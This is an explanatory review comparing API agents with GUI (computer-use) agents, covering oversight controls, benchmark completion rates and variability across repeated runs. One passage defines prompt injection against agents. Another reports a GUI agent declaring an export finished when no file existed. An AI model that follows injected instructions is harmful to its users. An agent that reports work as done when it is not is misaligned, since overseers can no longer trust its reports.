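# API agents and GUI agents compared in controllability, guarantees and variability

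## What is an API agent, and what is a GUI agent?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out requests in other software. For example, when a person asks for a meeting on Thursday, the model chooses the operations that will add it to the calendar. Software usually has more than one interface. An API agent uses an application programming interface (API), which is a set of functions that a service exposes to other programs. The agent calls these functions and reads structured replies. A GUI agent uses a graphical user interface (GUI), which is the windows, menus and buttons that people use. It acts by clicking, typing and scrolling, and many developers call it a computer-use agent.

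API agents came first, in products such as Microsoft's Copilot. GUI agents followed once models could interpret images as well as text. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*, a survey by a mostly Microsoft group (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), argues that GUI agents are practical because many applications keep their functions closed to outside programs, while most software can be operated through its graphical interface without the vendor's help.

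### The loop that both kinds run

Both kinds of agent repeat a cycle of observing, choosing an action and acting. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for screen control with the company's Claude models, calls this the "agent loop". The model only requests actions, such as a click at a certain position. A surrounding program, called the scaffolding, performs them, sends back the results as observations and keeps the history. The cycle ends when the model answers without requesting another action, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

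Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write the loop for a GUI agent as

aₜ ~ π(· | q, hₜ),  (sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = S(sₜ, aₜ)

where q is the task, S the software, sₜ its state at step t, oₜ what the agent observes, aₜ the action, π the agent, and hₜ the history of observations and actions so far. The formulas fit an API agent equally well if aₜ is a function call instead of a click and oₜ a structured reply instead of a screenshot. In both cases the agent sees oₜ and not sₜ, so it has to infer, or ask for, whatever the observation leaves out. The sign ~ means that the agent draws its action from a probability distribution. The same history can therefore lead to different actions on different runs, whichever interface the agent uses.

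A GUI agent's behavior also depends on its scaffolding. Aggarwal and Welleck let their model send up to 16 inputs before the next screenshot, and removed the oldest ten screenshots whenever the history reached twenty. A developer who chose other numbers could get a different agent from the same model and screen.

### One calendar event, done both ways

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the contrast with a request to schedule a one-hour meeting on Google Calendar for "LLM Agent" at 4 pm on March 8.

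Google offers calendar functions to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which services offer tools to agents. An MCP tool, as Google's *MCP Reference* defines it, is a function that a server exposes to a model or AI application so that it can perform an action. Each tool comes with a tool schema, a machine-readable description of its name, parameters, types and purpose. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the tool for this job requires a title, a start time and an end time, and everything else is optional. In simplified notation the whole task is one call:

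```
create_event(
  summary   = "LLM Agent",
  startTime = "2027-03-08T16:00:00",
  endTime   = "2027-03-08T17:00:00"
)
```

The model has already interpreted the request by turning "one hour" into an end time and adding a year that the user never gave. The server fills in the user's main calendar and time zone, then returns a record of the event containing an identifier, a status such as "confirmed", a link, the title, and the start and end times.

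Google wrote parts of this schema for a language model. In the description of the start time, it tells the model to leave out any time-zone offset unless the user stated one. The Calendar API's own method for creating events, documented in Google's *Events*, requires an offset or a named time zone and makes the title optional. The operation is the same, but the rules for calling it differ because each set was designed for a different kind of caller.

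For people, Google's *Create an event* gives the steps as opening Calendar, clicking a free time, adding a title and clicking Save. A GUI agent that starts with the calendar open in a browser might proceed like this (the coordinates are invented):

1. Take a screenshot, which shows the current week.
2. Click through to the week of March 8, and take another screenshot to see whether the right week has come up.
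3. Click where the column for Monday the 8th meets the 4 pm line, at pixel (431, 655).
4. Type "LLM Agent".
5. Take a screenshot, read the start and end times in the form, and correct them if the event does not run from 4 to 5.
6. Click Save, take a last screenshot, and look for the new block in the calendar.

Step 3 depends on grounding, which means finding the place on the screen that corresponds to an intended action. A click slightly too high books an earlier slot. Step 4 depends on step 3, because typed text goes to whatever field has the keyboard focus. In Anthropic's system, the scaffolding may return only "OK" after a click or keystroke. This confirms that it delivered the input, but the model needs a screenshot to see what the calendar did with it. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after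 every step. The model can shorten the exchange by requesting a click, some typing and a screenshot in one response. The scaffolding then runs them in order and should stop at the first failure.

### Three differences

An API action's name and parameters show what it is supposed to do, so a person can understand the call above before it runs, and a simple program can check it against a rule. Google also labels its tools. It marks create_event as non-destructive and as not idempotent, which means that an identical second call can have a further effect, in this case a duplicate event. What a left click at (431, 655) does depends on what is on the screen. At another moment, the same pixel could belong to a Delete button or to a link in somebody's invitation.

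Names and labels are only the developer's description, and Google notes that most client programs treat the labels as untrusted. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found commands that did not behave as documented. In one failed run, an agent ran a command on a native file from FreeCAD, a design program, and the command tried to parse the file as a different format and crashed.

An API reply contains the result of an action, while a screen shows part of it. For a calendar event, the returned record gives the exact times the server stored. A GUI agent can check the event's block on the calendar page, but it has to find the block and read it correctly, and many consequences of an action never appear on the screen. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, one GUI agent had to label an audio track and export the labels to a text file. It made the labels correctly, went through an export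 dialog and declared the job finished, but the file did not exist. The error was caught by the verifier, a program that checks whether the final state of the software matches the task.

Structured replies can also leave out useful information, since they contain only the fields that a developer chose. Google's event record, for example, has no field for clashes with other events. A person or a GUI agent looking at the page may notice that 4 pm is already taken, but an API agent has to think to request the day's events first. Zhou and colleagues describe a command-line agent that could not read the preferences of Audacity, an audio editor. It changed a setting that had a plausible name but was the wrong one.

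The third difference is coverage, the share of an application's functions that an interface lets the agent reach. An API offers only the functions its developer exposed. Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server* lists eight tools, which let an agent create, read, update, delete and list events, list calendars, respond to an invitation and get a suggested time. None of them creates a new calendar, which a person can do from the web page. A GUI agent can reach nearly everything available to the person whose session it uses, including the account settings and every delete button.

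### Forms in between

Many working systems fit neither description exactly.

| Form | What the agent reads | How it acts | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tool | Tool schema, structured replies | Named function calls | API agent |
| Skill layer | Command descriptions, text output | A curated set of application commands | API agent |
| Function wrapped around a screen workflow | Structured replies | Named calls, with GUI automation underneath | API agent, with a GUI agent's dependence on layout |
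| Accessibility tree | List of screen elements | Clicks and typing | GUI agent |
| Page code | The contents and structure of a web page | Operations on page elements | GUI agent |
| Free shell | Files and text output | Any command or program | Neither |

The accessibility tree is the structured list of screen elements that software provides for assistive technology such as screen readers. It reduces the grounding work for a GUI agent because it includes the names of buttons. Page code gives similar help on the web, and Anthropic offers a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself. An instruction to press the element named "Save" is easier to interpret than a pair of coordinates, but the reader still has to work out what the page will save.

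An API function can also be a wrapper around a GUI. Zhang and colleagues imagine an accounting program that exposes a function, GenerateReport(startDate, endDate), which operates the program's old dialog boxes to produce the report. The agent only calls the function, but a redesign of the dialog boxes can still break the function.

A command-line interface (CLI) agent acts through text commands, and how closely it resembles an API agent depends on which commands it may use. Zhou and colleagues tested agents on a skill layer, a curated set of commands that exposes an application's operations. The agents could gather information with the shell, the operating system's general command line, but had to make every change through the curated commands. An agent restricted this way is a reasonable stand-in for an API agent. However, the restriction was an instruction in the prompt, so it depended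 on the model's compliance.

An agent with an unrestricted shell is not an API agent, although researchers often label both "CLI". It can write and run any program, including one that edits an application's files directly. It has no fixed list of actions, a command's name may reveal little about its effects, and the agent may reach things that neither the API nor the screen exposes. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares GUI agents with an agent that had Bash (a standard shell) and Python in addition to application commands. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) makes a similar comparison on phone tasks, with agents that had only Bash. Because these results are about agents that write code, they transfer poorly to an agent limited to eight calendar functions.

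Commercial products also mix the forms. Anthropic's introductory example of computer use gives Claude a shell and a text editor, which it typically uses alongside the screen. A hybrid agent, in the narrower sense, is one that can use both function calls and the screen.

### Controllability, guarantee and variability

Controllability is how closely people can limit beforehand what an agent may do, and how well they can watch, stop and correct it while it works. For example, the calendar tool's create_event call requires write permission, so a user who grants only read permissions blocks it. With a GUI agent, a developer can have a person confirm consequential actions. Anthropic advises making that check before each action in a batch, because one batch can complete a multistep operation.

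A guarantee is a statement that holds on every run, under stated conditions, because something outside the model enforces it. For example, "this agent cannot create events" is a guarantee if the server rejects any call that would create one. A success rate, such as "this agent books the right slot 95% of the time", is a measurement, and even a higher rate would not make it a guarantee. Guarantees also tend to be narrow. The server can reject a forbidden call, but it cannot detect that a permitted booking is for the wrong Monday.

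Prompt injection is the hardest case for both ideas. In this attack, someone places text or images in what an agent reads so that the agent follows their instructions. Anthropic warns of it in web pages and screenshots, and Google warns of it in the data its calendar server handles, so it can affect both GUI agents and API agents.

Variability is how much outcomes differ when the same agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting state. It is different from unevenness across tasks. For example, Zhou and colleagues report that a CLI agent passed 9.8% of tasks in one category of work and 100% in another. That is unevenness, because an agent that behaved identically on every repetition could produce the same figures.

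### The received view

The best-known comparison of the two designs is the one that Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft published in March 2025. They contrast them on nine dimensions:

| Dimension | API agents | GUI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Text-based function calls | Screenshots or accessibility trees |
| Reliability | Higher, given well-defined functions | Lower, because of visual errors and layout changes |
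| Efficiency | One call can finish a complex task | Many small steps |
| Availability | Only published functions | Any visible element |
| Flexibility | Bound by existing functions | Adapts to new or unexposed features |
| Security | Separate controls on each function | Riskier, because access is broad |
| Maintainability | Stable while the API keeps its versions | Breaks when the interface changes |
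| Transparency | Work often hidden from the user | Each step visible |
| Human-like interaction | None | Imitates a user's actions |

They therefore recommend API agents where stable, documented functions exist, GUI agents for older software and visual work, and hybrids where an API covers only part of the job.

Zhang and colleagues argued from the design of the two kinds of agent and from earlier literature, without running their own experiments, and this supports some of the nine entries better than others. Modality and human-like interaction more or less restate the definitions. Availability and flexibility follow from who decides what the interface exposes. Reliability, efficiency and maintainability are claims about performance, which can change as models improve. The reliability claim applies only to agents with stable, well-defined functions to call. The transparency entry seems to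 describe how products display their work more than what the interface permits, since a developer could show the user every function call with its parameters.

Matched tests from 2026 support part of this view. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the strongest agent on the skill layer was much faster than the strongest GUI agent, as the entry on efficiency would suggest, but it completed fewer tasks until the researchers repaired gaps in its commands. Aggarwal and Welleck gave the same model either a screen or equivalent functions on four navigation and segmentation tasks, which are very different from office software tasks, and the scores were within four points of each other.

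## Which kind completes more tasks, and at what cost?

In two matched desktop tests from 2026, GUI agents completed more tasks than agents using commands, but took longer. The interface alone doesn't determine either result, and agents using commands do much better on some requests, such as totaling expenses over many records.

### Why most benchmark scores cannot answer the question

Most benchmarks test one kind of agent. OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, mainly tests GUI agents, while benchmarks for API agents have their own tasks and functions. If a GUI agent scores 75% on one benchmark and an API agent scores 85% on another, the API agent may be better, or it may have had easier tasks, simpler starting states, a more lenient verifier or more powerful actions. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations varied all of these at once, so readers cannot tell from the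 scores how much the interface contributed.

The choice of tasks alone can favor one kind of agent. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* argues that phone benchmarks leave out requests that no sequence of taps can fulfill, because their designers built the tasks around the screen. Some verifiers also work for only one kind of agent. The same study had to exclude the AndroidLab benchmark because its verifier reads the state of the screen, and an agent working in a terminal may never open the app. Verifiers also make ordinary mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong.

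A matched test compares interfaces on the same task, with the same starting state and verifier and ideally the same model. *MCPWorld* (2025) used this design with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which attempted each task with GUI tools, with MCP tools and with both. That model is now several generations old, so the tests from 2026 are a better guide to current agents, although some of them use different models for the two interfaces.

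### The 440-task comparison

Zhou and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests. They started from existing desktop tasks and kept the applications that had a skill layer from CLI-Anything, a public project that packages applications as command-line tools. The original instructions told the agent which steps to take in the GUI, so the researchers rewrote them to describe only the desired outcome. They also removed tasks that made sense through only one interface and added others to balance the set. The final set had 440 tasks in 18 applications, including LibreOffice, Audacity, Zoom and Chrome. An agent passed a task only if the final state satisfied all of the verifier's checks.

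If the skills offered no way to do a task, the prompt told the CLI agent to declare it infeasible instead of editing the files directly, so a missing command usually meant a failed task.

Three models appeared on both sides, while GPT-5.5 appeared only on the command side. The last column shows the agent time spent per completed task, calculated as the average time divided by the completion rate.

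| Model and interface | Tasks completed | Average time per task | Time per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GUI | 59.1% | 456 s | 771 s |
| GPT-5.4, commands | 24.3% | 254 s | 1,047 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GUI | 55.9% | 346 s | 620 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7, commands | 24.3% | 249 s | 1,024 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GUI | 49.1% | 245 s | 500 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, commands | 25.2% | 209 s | 828 s |
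| GPT-5.5, commands | 48.2% | 188 s | 390 s |

In this study, the GUI agent completed about twice as many tasks as the CLI agent when both used the same model. The usual summary compares the best agent on each side, 59.1% for GUI and 48.2% for CLI, which understates the difference because the best CLI agent used a newer model. Even the same-model comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the interface, because the scaffolding also changed. The CLI runs used Codex and Claude Code, which are OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding agents.

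Within pairs, each of the three models was faster on average with commands, by 15% for Sonnet 4.6 and 44% for GPT-5.4, but these averages include failed attempts. An agent that quickly gives up because it finds no suitable command lowers the average without completing the task. Per completed task, all three models took less time through the GUI. Among the command agents, only GPT-5.5, which completed nearly half of the tasks, was also faster than the GUI agents by this measure.

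Commands did better on some kinds of work than the totals suggest. GPT-5.4 completed 61.2% of tasks in computer-aided design (CAD) and 3D modeling with commands and 46.9% through the GUI. In visual design, it scored 47.1% both ways. Many visual design tasks are less visual than they sound. One asks for a diagram with 12 labeled shapes and at least nine connectors. An agent can add each of these with a command, while a GUI agent has to place and join them on screen. But GPT-5.4 failed every spreadsheet and web browsing task with commands, while through the GUI it completed 61.1% of the spreadsheet tasks and 88.2% of the web browsing tasks.

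### Why the agents failed

Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed runs from the best agent of each kind and assigned each run one main cause. For the CLI agent, 93.8% of the failures came from the skill layer, where a command was missing or did not work as documented. The GUI agent had the necessary controls on its screen but often failed to use them properly. In 61.3% of its failures, it made a workflow error, such as doing steps in the wrong order, skipping a confirmation or stopping too early. In the other 38.7%, it could not find the right menu or control. The researchers caution that these two causes often overlap.

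Two tasks show the contrast. One asked for a four-page diagram of a software system. The CLI agents created the pages, shapes and connectors directly, while the GUI agents reached their step limit with much of the diagram still missing. The other asked for four chapter labels on an audiobook in Audacity. The GUI agents added them through the program's visible label track. The CLI agents could not, because the commands did not reliably create a label track in the project file.

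Some failures may be due more to the verifier than to the agent. In one FreeCAD task, the user wanted a sphere with a radius of 15 mm and the label "Planet". The CLI agent made and saved a sphere-like object but used Planet as its internal name. FreeCAD's GUI would have assigned the internal name Sphere automatically, and the verifier checked for that name. A user might not have minded the difference. Checks like this one favor GUI agents, which get the default names without having to know them.

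The researchers also tested whether GUI agents fail because they do not know the menus. They rewrote 176 tasks to include the menu paths, dialog steps and order of actions, and gave them to GPT-5.4. The average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but the completion rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or about one extra task. Not knowing the menus therefore seems to explain some of the wasted time but few of the failures. The agent still had to find each element on the screen and keep track of a long sequence of actions.

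### Repairing the commands

To find out how much the missing commands mattered, Zhou and colleagues first measured the coverage of the skill layer. They listed every checkpoint, or fact about the final state that the verifiers could check. Codex with GPT-5.5 then compared the verifier code with the skill code and marked whether a command could reliably produce the state each checkpoint required. Coverage, the share of checkpoints for which a command could do this, was 37.6%. Agents can still complete a larger share of tasks than this, probably because some checkpoints matter to many more tasks than others. GPT-5.5 completed 48.2% of the tasks with these commands.

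Codex then added or fixed commands until the skills could satisfy every checkpoint, and the researchers inspected each phase. With the repaired skills, GPT-5.5 completed 69.3% of the same 440 tasks, and its average time fell from 188 to 163 seconds. The results below are split by kind of work, with GPT-5.4 as the GUI agent. The task counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Kind of work | Tasks | GUI | Original commands | Repaired commands |
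|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 51 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Audio | 49 | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 49 | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| CAD and 3D | 49 | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Graphics debugging | 41 | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 39 | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Video and streaming | 38 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Presentations | 32 | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
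| Communication | 20 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Game development | 19 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Web | 17 | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All | 440 | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

The declines of three tasks in documents and two in spreadsheets could easily be chance. The web result is harder to dismiss, because the agent completed 6 of 17 tasks both before and after the repair, even though the repaired commands could produce every state that the verifier checked. Some of the difficulty must lie in choosing and combining the commands, or in something else that the GUI makes easier.

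Zhou and colleagues describe 69.3% as an upper bound, because the people and the model repairing the skills knew what the verifiers would check. A developer who writes commands for ordinary users does not know what those users will ask for next and will leave some gaps, so the same agent would probably do worse with such commands. The bound does not apply to CLI agents in general, since a better model with the same commands might complete some of the 135 tasks this agent failed.

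The command agent's ten-point lead over the GUI agent does not show that commands are the better interface, because the GUI agent used an older model and had no comparable repair. The 21-point gain from the repair is stronger evidence, because the model, tasks and verifiers stayed the same. It shows that gaps in the commands had limited the command agent's performance.

MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple's macOS, gives similar evidence without verifier-based repair. According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 73.7% of the tasks in OpenClaw, a framework with a library of ready-made skills, and 39.2% with only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. OpenClaw reached 89.4% on the tasks for which it had a skill, while a screen-only agent reached 55.9% on the same tasks. Most models did worse in OpenClaw than through the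 screen alone when it had no skill for the task.

### Agents that can also write code

*OpenComputer* compares GUI and CLI agents on 343 tasks in 14 applications, excluding applications whose tasks did not suit a terminal. The CLI agent had the CLI-Anything skills too, but it could also write its own code. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model tested both ways, completed 73.0% of the tasks through the GUI, in 622 seconds on average, and 67.2% with commands and code, in 141 seconds.

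The GUI agent's lead is about 20 tasks, much smaller than the 24-point lead the same model had in the 440-task study. The task sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but an agent that can write scripts seems able to make up for many missing commands. Writing scripts also changed how long the work took. Sonnet 4.6 took about 210 seconds per completed task with commands and code, and about 850 seconds through the GUI.

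A GUI agent's speed depends a good deal on the model and the scaffolding, so OpenComputer's GUI times may not be typical of the interface. GPT-5.4 completed slightly more of the same tasks through the GUI (75.2%) and averaged 288 seconds, less than half of Sonnet's time. On the full set of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.4 needed 19 steps per task and Sonnet needed 31.5, partly because GPT-5.4 often put several inputs into one step. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Sonnet averaged only 245 seconds through the GUI.

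*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* makes the strongest case for command-line agents, on Android phones. Its agents worked through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that gives access to a phone's files, databases and system services. The researchers used two existing benchmarks, AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, and a suite of 45 task templates that they designed to show what commands do well. The best agents that they ran themselves scored as follows:

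| Test | Best GUI agent | Best CLI agent |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, 116 tasks | 69.3% | 71.8% |
| MobileWorld, 117 tasks | 43.2% | 51.9% |
| Suite favoring commands, 45 templates | 33.3% | 68.9% |

No model was used in both a GUI agent and a CLI agent. The GUI agents used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, two of them trained specially for phones, while the best CLI agent was Claude Code with Opus 4.7, a large commercial model. The small leads on the two existing benchmarks could therefore come entirely from the difference in models. Other GUI agents have higher reported scores than those in the table, including 77.6% on AndroidWorld, but the researchers could not reproduce that result because its evaluation code is not public.

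The suite was bound to favor command-line (CLI) agents, since the researchers checked that each task had a command-line solution. Its tasks include deleting every file of a certain type, finding expenses above the user's average, and listing which apps have permission to see the phone's location. Another task, checking whether anybody texted during yesterday's meetings, requires information from two apps. On tasks across several apps, no GUI agent scored above 11.1%, while the CLI agents scored between 25.9% and 48.1%.

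The researchers conclude that the difference comes from the interface and not from the choice of model. Their design cannot establish that, but one result supports it. A CLI agent using MiniMax M2.7, a weaker model, scored 57.2% on AndroidWorld, below the best GUI agent's 69.3%. On the suite, the same CLI agent scored 66.7%, twice the GUI agent's score. A difference in general ability would not reverse the order. However, the suite may have been unfamiliar to GUI models trained on more ordinary phone tasks, so the results do not show how well a large commercial model would do through the screen.

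Even when people prepared the solutions and outside professionals reviewed them, commands could complete only 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks. Most of the remaining tasks involved images or sound, such as copying details from a photographed receipt or recording audio.

Another experiment is more relevant to API agents because it compared an open shell with a few defined functions. The researchers gave their CLI agents four extra tools for AndroidWorld: one each for querying databases, finding files, reading files and writing files. In one scaffolding, GPT-5.3 Codex's score rose from 48.9% to 63.2%, while the model's running cost fell from $11.08 to $7.97. The tools handled quotation marks and special characters that the agent had often got wrong in shell commands. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.8% with and without the tools and cost slightly more with them.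 Well-defined functions can help a weaker model avoid errors that a stronger model would not make.

### A screen built for the task

Missing functions and awkward screens both complicate the desktop results. Aggarwal and Welleck avoided these problems by writing their own program for each of four tasks, with the same operations available on a screen and as functions. The tasks come from robotics and vision research. Two require moving through a building, one requires marking part of a 3D scan, and one requires tracking objects in a video.

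| Task | Measure | API | GUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation from instructions | Runs ending within 3 m of the target | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Navigation with a guide | Runs ending at the destination | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking part of a 3D scan | Average precision | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Tracking objects in a video | Combined accuracy score | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The GUI scored higher on two tasks and the API on the other two. Aggarwal and Welleck used a subset of the tasks in each competition and do not report how many, so differences this small mean little. They also made the screens for these tasks, with a few relevant controls and keyboard shortcuts, whereas an office program has hundreds of commands in nested menus, most of them irrelevant to any one task. The experiment shows that an agent can use a screen without losing much accuracy if the screen is simple and both interfaces offer the same operations.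 It does not measure speed, and Aggarwal and Welleck expect that efficiency may still differ.

They see this as part of a longer trend. They say GUI agents were far behind agents with task-specific APIs only two years earlier, citing, among other evidence, *Beyond Browsing*, a 2024 paper by Song, Xu and colleagues on web agents that call APIs. They cite their own *Programming with Pixels* (2026) as evidence that the gap then narrowed from one generation of Claude models to the next. The latest work they cite is NeoCognition's *ApprenticeBench* (2026), in which the strongest agents did at least as well through GUIs as through APIs. Aggarwal and Welleck give no figures for these works, so their summary supports the direction of the trend but not its size. The 440-task study fits that direction, since all three models tested on both sides did better through the GUI, although the commands' poor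 coverage was a large part of the reason.

### How good GUI agents are now

GUI agents have improved quickly on OSWorld. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, developers have reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4, 73.1% for Kimi K2.6 and 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) gives an OSWorld score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any model in the matched desktop tests. Current GUI agents may therefore do better than those tests suggest, but current CLI agents may too, so new GUI scores alone cannot show whether the difference between them has changed.

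These figures are rates of completing whole tasks, which differ from scores that give credit for partial progress. On OpenComputer, GPT-5.4 passed 88.4% of the checks in an average task but passed every check in only 68.3% of tasks. The lower number is more relevant to a user who needs a finished document. Dong's own benchmark, OSWorld-Pro, divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether the agent met them. Opus 5 scores 75.7% on it. Because this score measures subgoals and uses a different method of judging, the difference from 83.4% does not show that the agent has become worse at finishing tasks.

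A high score on OSWorld also does not guarantee a similar score on other benchmarks. GPT-5.4 scored only about seven points lower on OpenComputer than on OSWorld, but GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small open model, fell from 52.3% to 5.7%.

### What depends on the interface, the coverage and the model

Some of the largest differences in completion rate come from the choice of model. Through the same GUI, agents in the 440-task study completed between 19.3% and 59.1% of the tasks. With the original commands, GPT-5.5's completion rate was 24 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's, slightly more than the 21 points GPT-5.5 gained when the commands were repaired. The best model for one interface may not be the best for the other. On MacAgentBench, GPT-5.4 led the screen-only agents with 58.4%, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude completed more tasks than GPT-5.4 when both had OpenClaw's skills.

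Even a better model cannot work around a missing function unless it has another way to do the task, such as writing code in OpenComputer. An API agent's completion rate is therefore weak evidence about API agents in general unless we know which functions the agent had.

The remaining effect of the interface depends mostly on the task. Commands suit requests that apply to many records or specify the exact structure of a file, because one command can replace a long series of clicks. The GUI suits tasks where the application supplies the steps and default values, or where the agent needs to see an image. Commands also usually save time, but only when they work well enough to finish the task. In the 440-task study, Claude Opus 4.7 took 28% less time per attempt with commands than with the GUI, but 65% more time per completed task.

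## How much does the result vary from one run to the next?

A completion rate is an average, so it does not show whether an agent that completed a task today will complete it again tomorrow. GUI agents often fail at tasks they have completed before. API agents can repeat a short task almost exactly, but their results also vary a lot on longer jobs, such as handling an airline customer's request over several messages.

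### Outcome, path and cost

Two runs of the same task can differ in outcome, in the path the agent takes and in cost. These can vary independently. For example, two runs may both book the right calendar slot, one in six actions and the other in fifteen. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each separately from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that repeated runs were more alike.

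| What is compared | How the score works |
|---|---|
| Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, averaged over tasks |
| Choice of actions | How similar the mix of action types is between two runs |
| Order of actions | How few edits would turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's |
| Cost | How small the spread in time, money and calls is, relative to the average |

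The outcome score is 1 if every run of a task succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. With four successes in five runs, it is 0.36. An agent that always fails scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside a completion rate. An early version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so scores from the preprint are not comparable with the current ones. The team explains the correction on its dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

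Variation in the steps an agent takes matters even when the outcome is right. A reviewer has to follow a new sequence each time, and a different sequence can go wrong in a different way.

### Counting only repeated success

The usual measure of repeatable success is pass^k, the estimated probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. It became common through τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service agents. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, then

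pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes, and researchers average it over all tasks. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, estimates the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For 8 successes in 10 runs, the two measures move in opposite directions:

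| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 56/120 = 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1/45 = 0.02 | 1.00 |

pass@k suits work where somebody can check several attempts and keep the best one. pass^k suits an agent that works unattended, since each failure then has consequences.

The last value of pass^k is very rough. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, it would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The formula gives 2% because only one of the 45 possible choices of eight runs avoids both failures. Such errors average out over many tasks, but ten runs of one task are too few to estimate the chance of eight successes in a row.

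Two agents with the same completion rate can have very different pass^3 scores, which measure the chance of completing a task in all three of three runs. An agent that completes the same 80% of tasks on every run and always fails the rest has a pass^3 of 0.80. One that has an 80% chance on every task has a pass^3 of 0.51. The first agent is easier to use because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

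### GUI agents on repeated desktop tasks

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, repeated the OSWorld desktop tasks to find out why a GUI agent that can do a task sometimes fails at it. They ran Agent S3, a GUI scaffold, with GPT-5 ten times on each task. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time. On the remaining 42% or so, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

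Stronger models also score lower when they must succeed on every run of a task. Over three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pass^1 of 70.2% and a pass^3 of 61.2%. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 50.8% and 35.7%.

One possible cause is the randomness with which a language model picks its next word. The researchers removed it by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always took the most probable option. They also ran the model so that other requests on the same server could not affect the result. In a further test, they had the model write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then gave it the same plan in every run. These tests used three small open models. Each cell gives pass^1, then pass^3.

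| Model | Normal sampling | No sampling randomness | No randomness and a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9%, 22.2% | 29.3%, 16.6% | 31.3%, 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6%, 12.5% | 25.9%, 18.0% | 26.2%, 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3%, 15.2% | 29.0%, 20.5% | 26.4%, 16.9% |

Removing the randomness helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS but hurt Qwen. The fixed plan brought Qwen back to about where it started, gave OpenCUA little further improvement, and erased most of UI-TARS's gain.

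### Why removing the randomness did not remove the failures

A model without sampling randomness repeats its choice only if it receives the same input. If the inputs had also been identical, each task would have succeeded in all three runs or in none, and pass^1 would have equaled pass^3. The two scores were still 8 to 13 points apart, so something other than sampling must have differed between runs. The most likely source is the software. For example, a page may load a second later in one run, so the screenshot shows it half finished and the agent clicks on something else. Every later action then starts from a different screen.

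The most probable action can be wrong. Without randomness, an agent that misreads a dialog box will tend to misread it in every run, while a little randomness sometimes gets it unstuck. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that this loss of flexibility is why removing randomness can make an agent less reliable.

One experiment tested the effect of the screen by changing the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icon style and time zone, none of which should affect how a task is done. For each task, it compared three runs on the normal desktop with one normal run and two on altered desktops. Claude's pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three runs, fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi's hardly changed. A redesign of the application would alter the screen far more and could lower the scores further.

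### Unclear instructions

Some of the inconsistency came from ambiguous instructions. One was "Make Times New Roman the default Font." GPT-5 reasonably changed the default for the open document, but the verifier checked the default for all future documents. Another instruction was to add a "note" to a slide. Kimi added a comment, but the verifier checked for speaker notes. When an instruction has two sensible readings, an agent can pass on one run and fail on the next even if it operates the software correctly both times.

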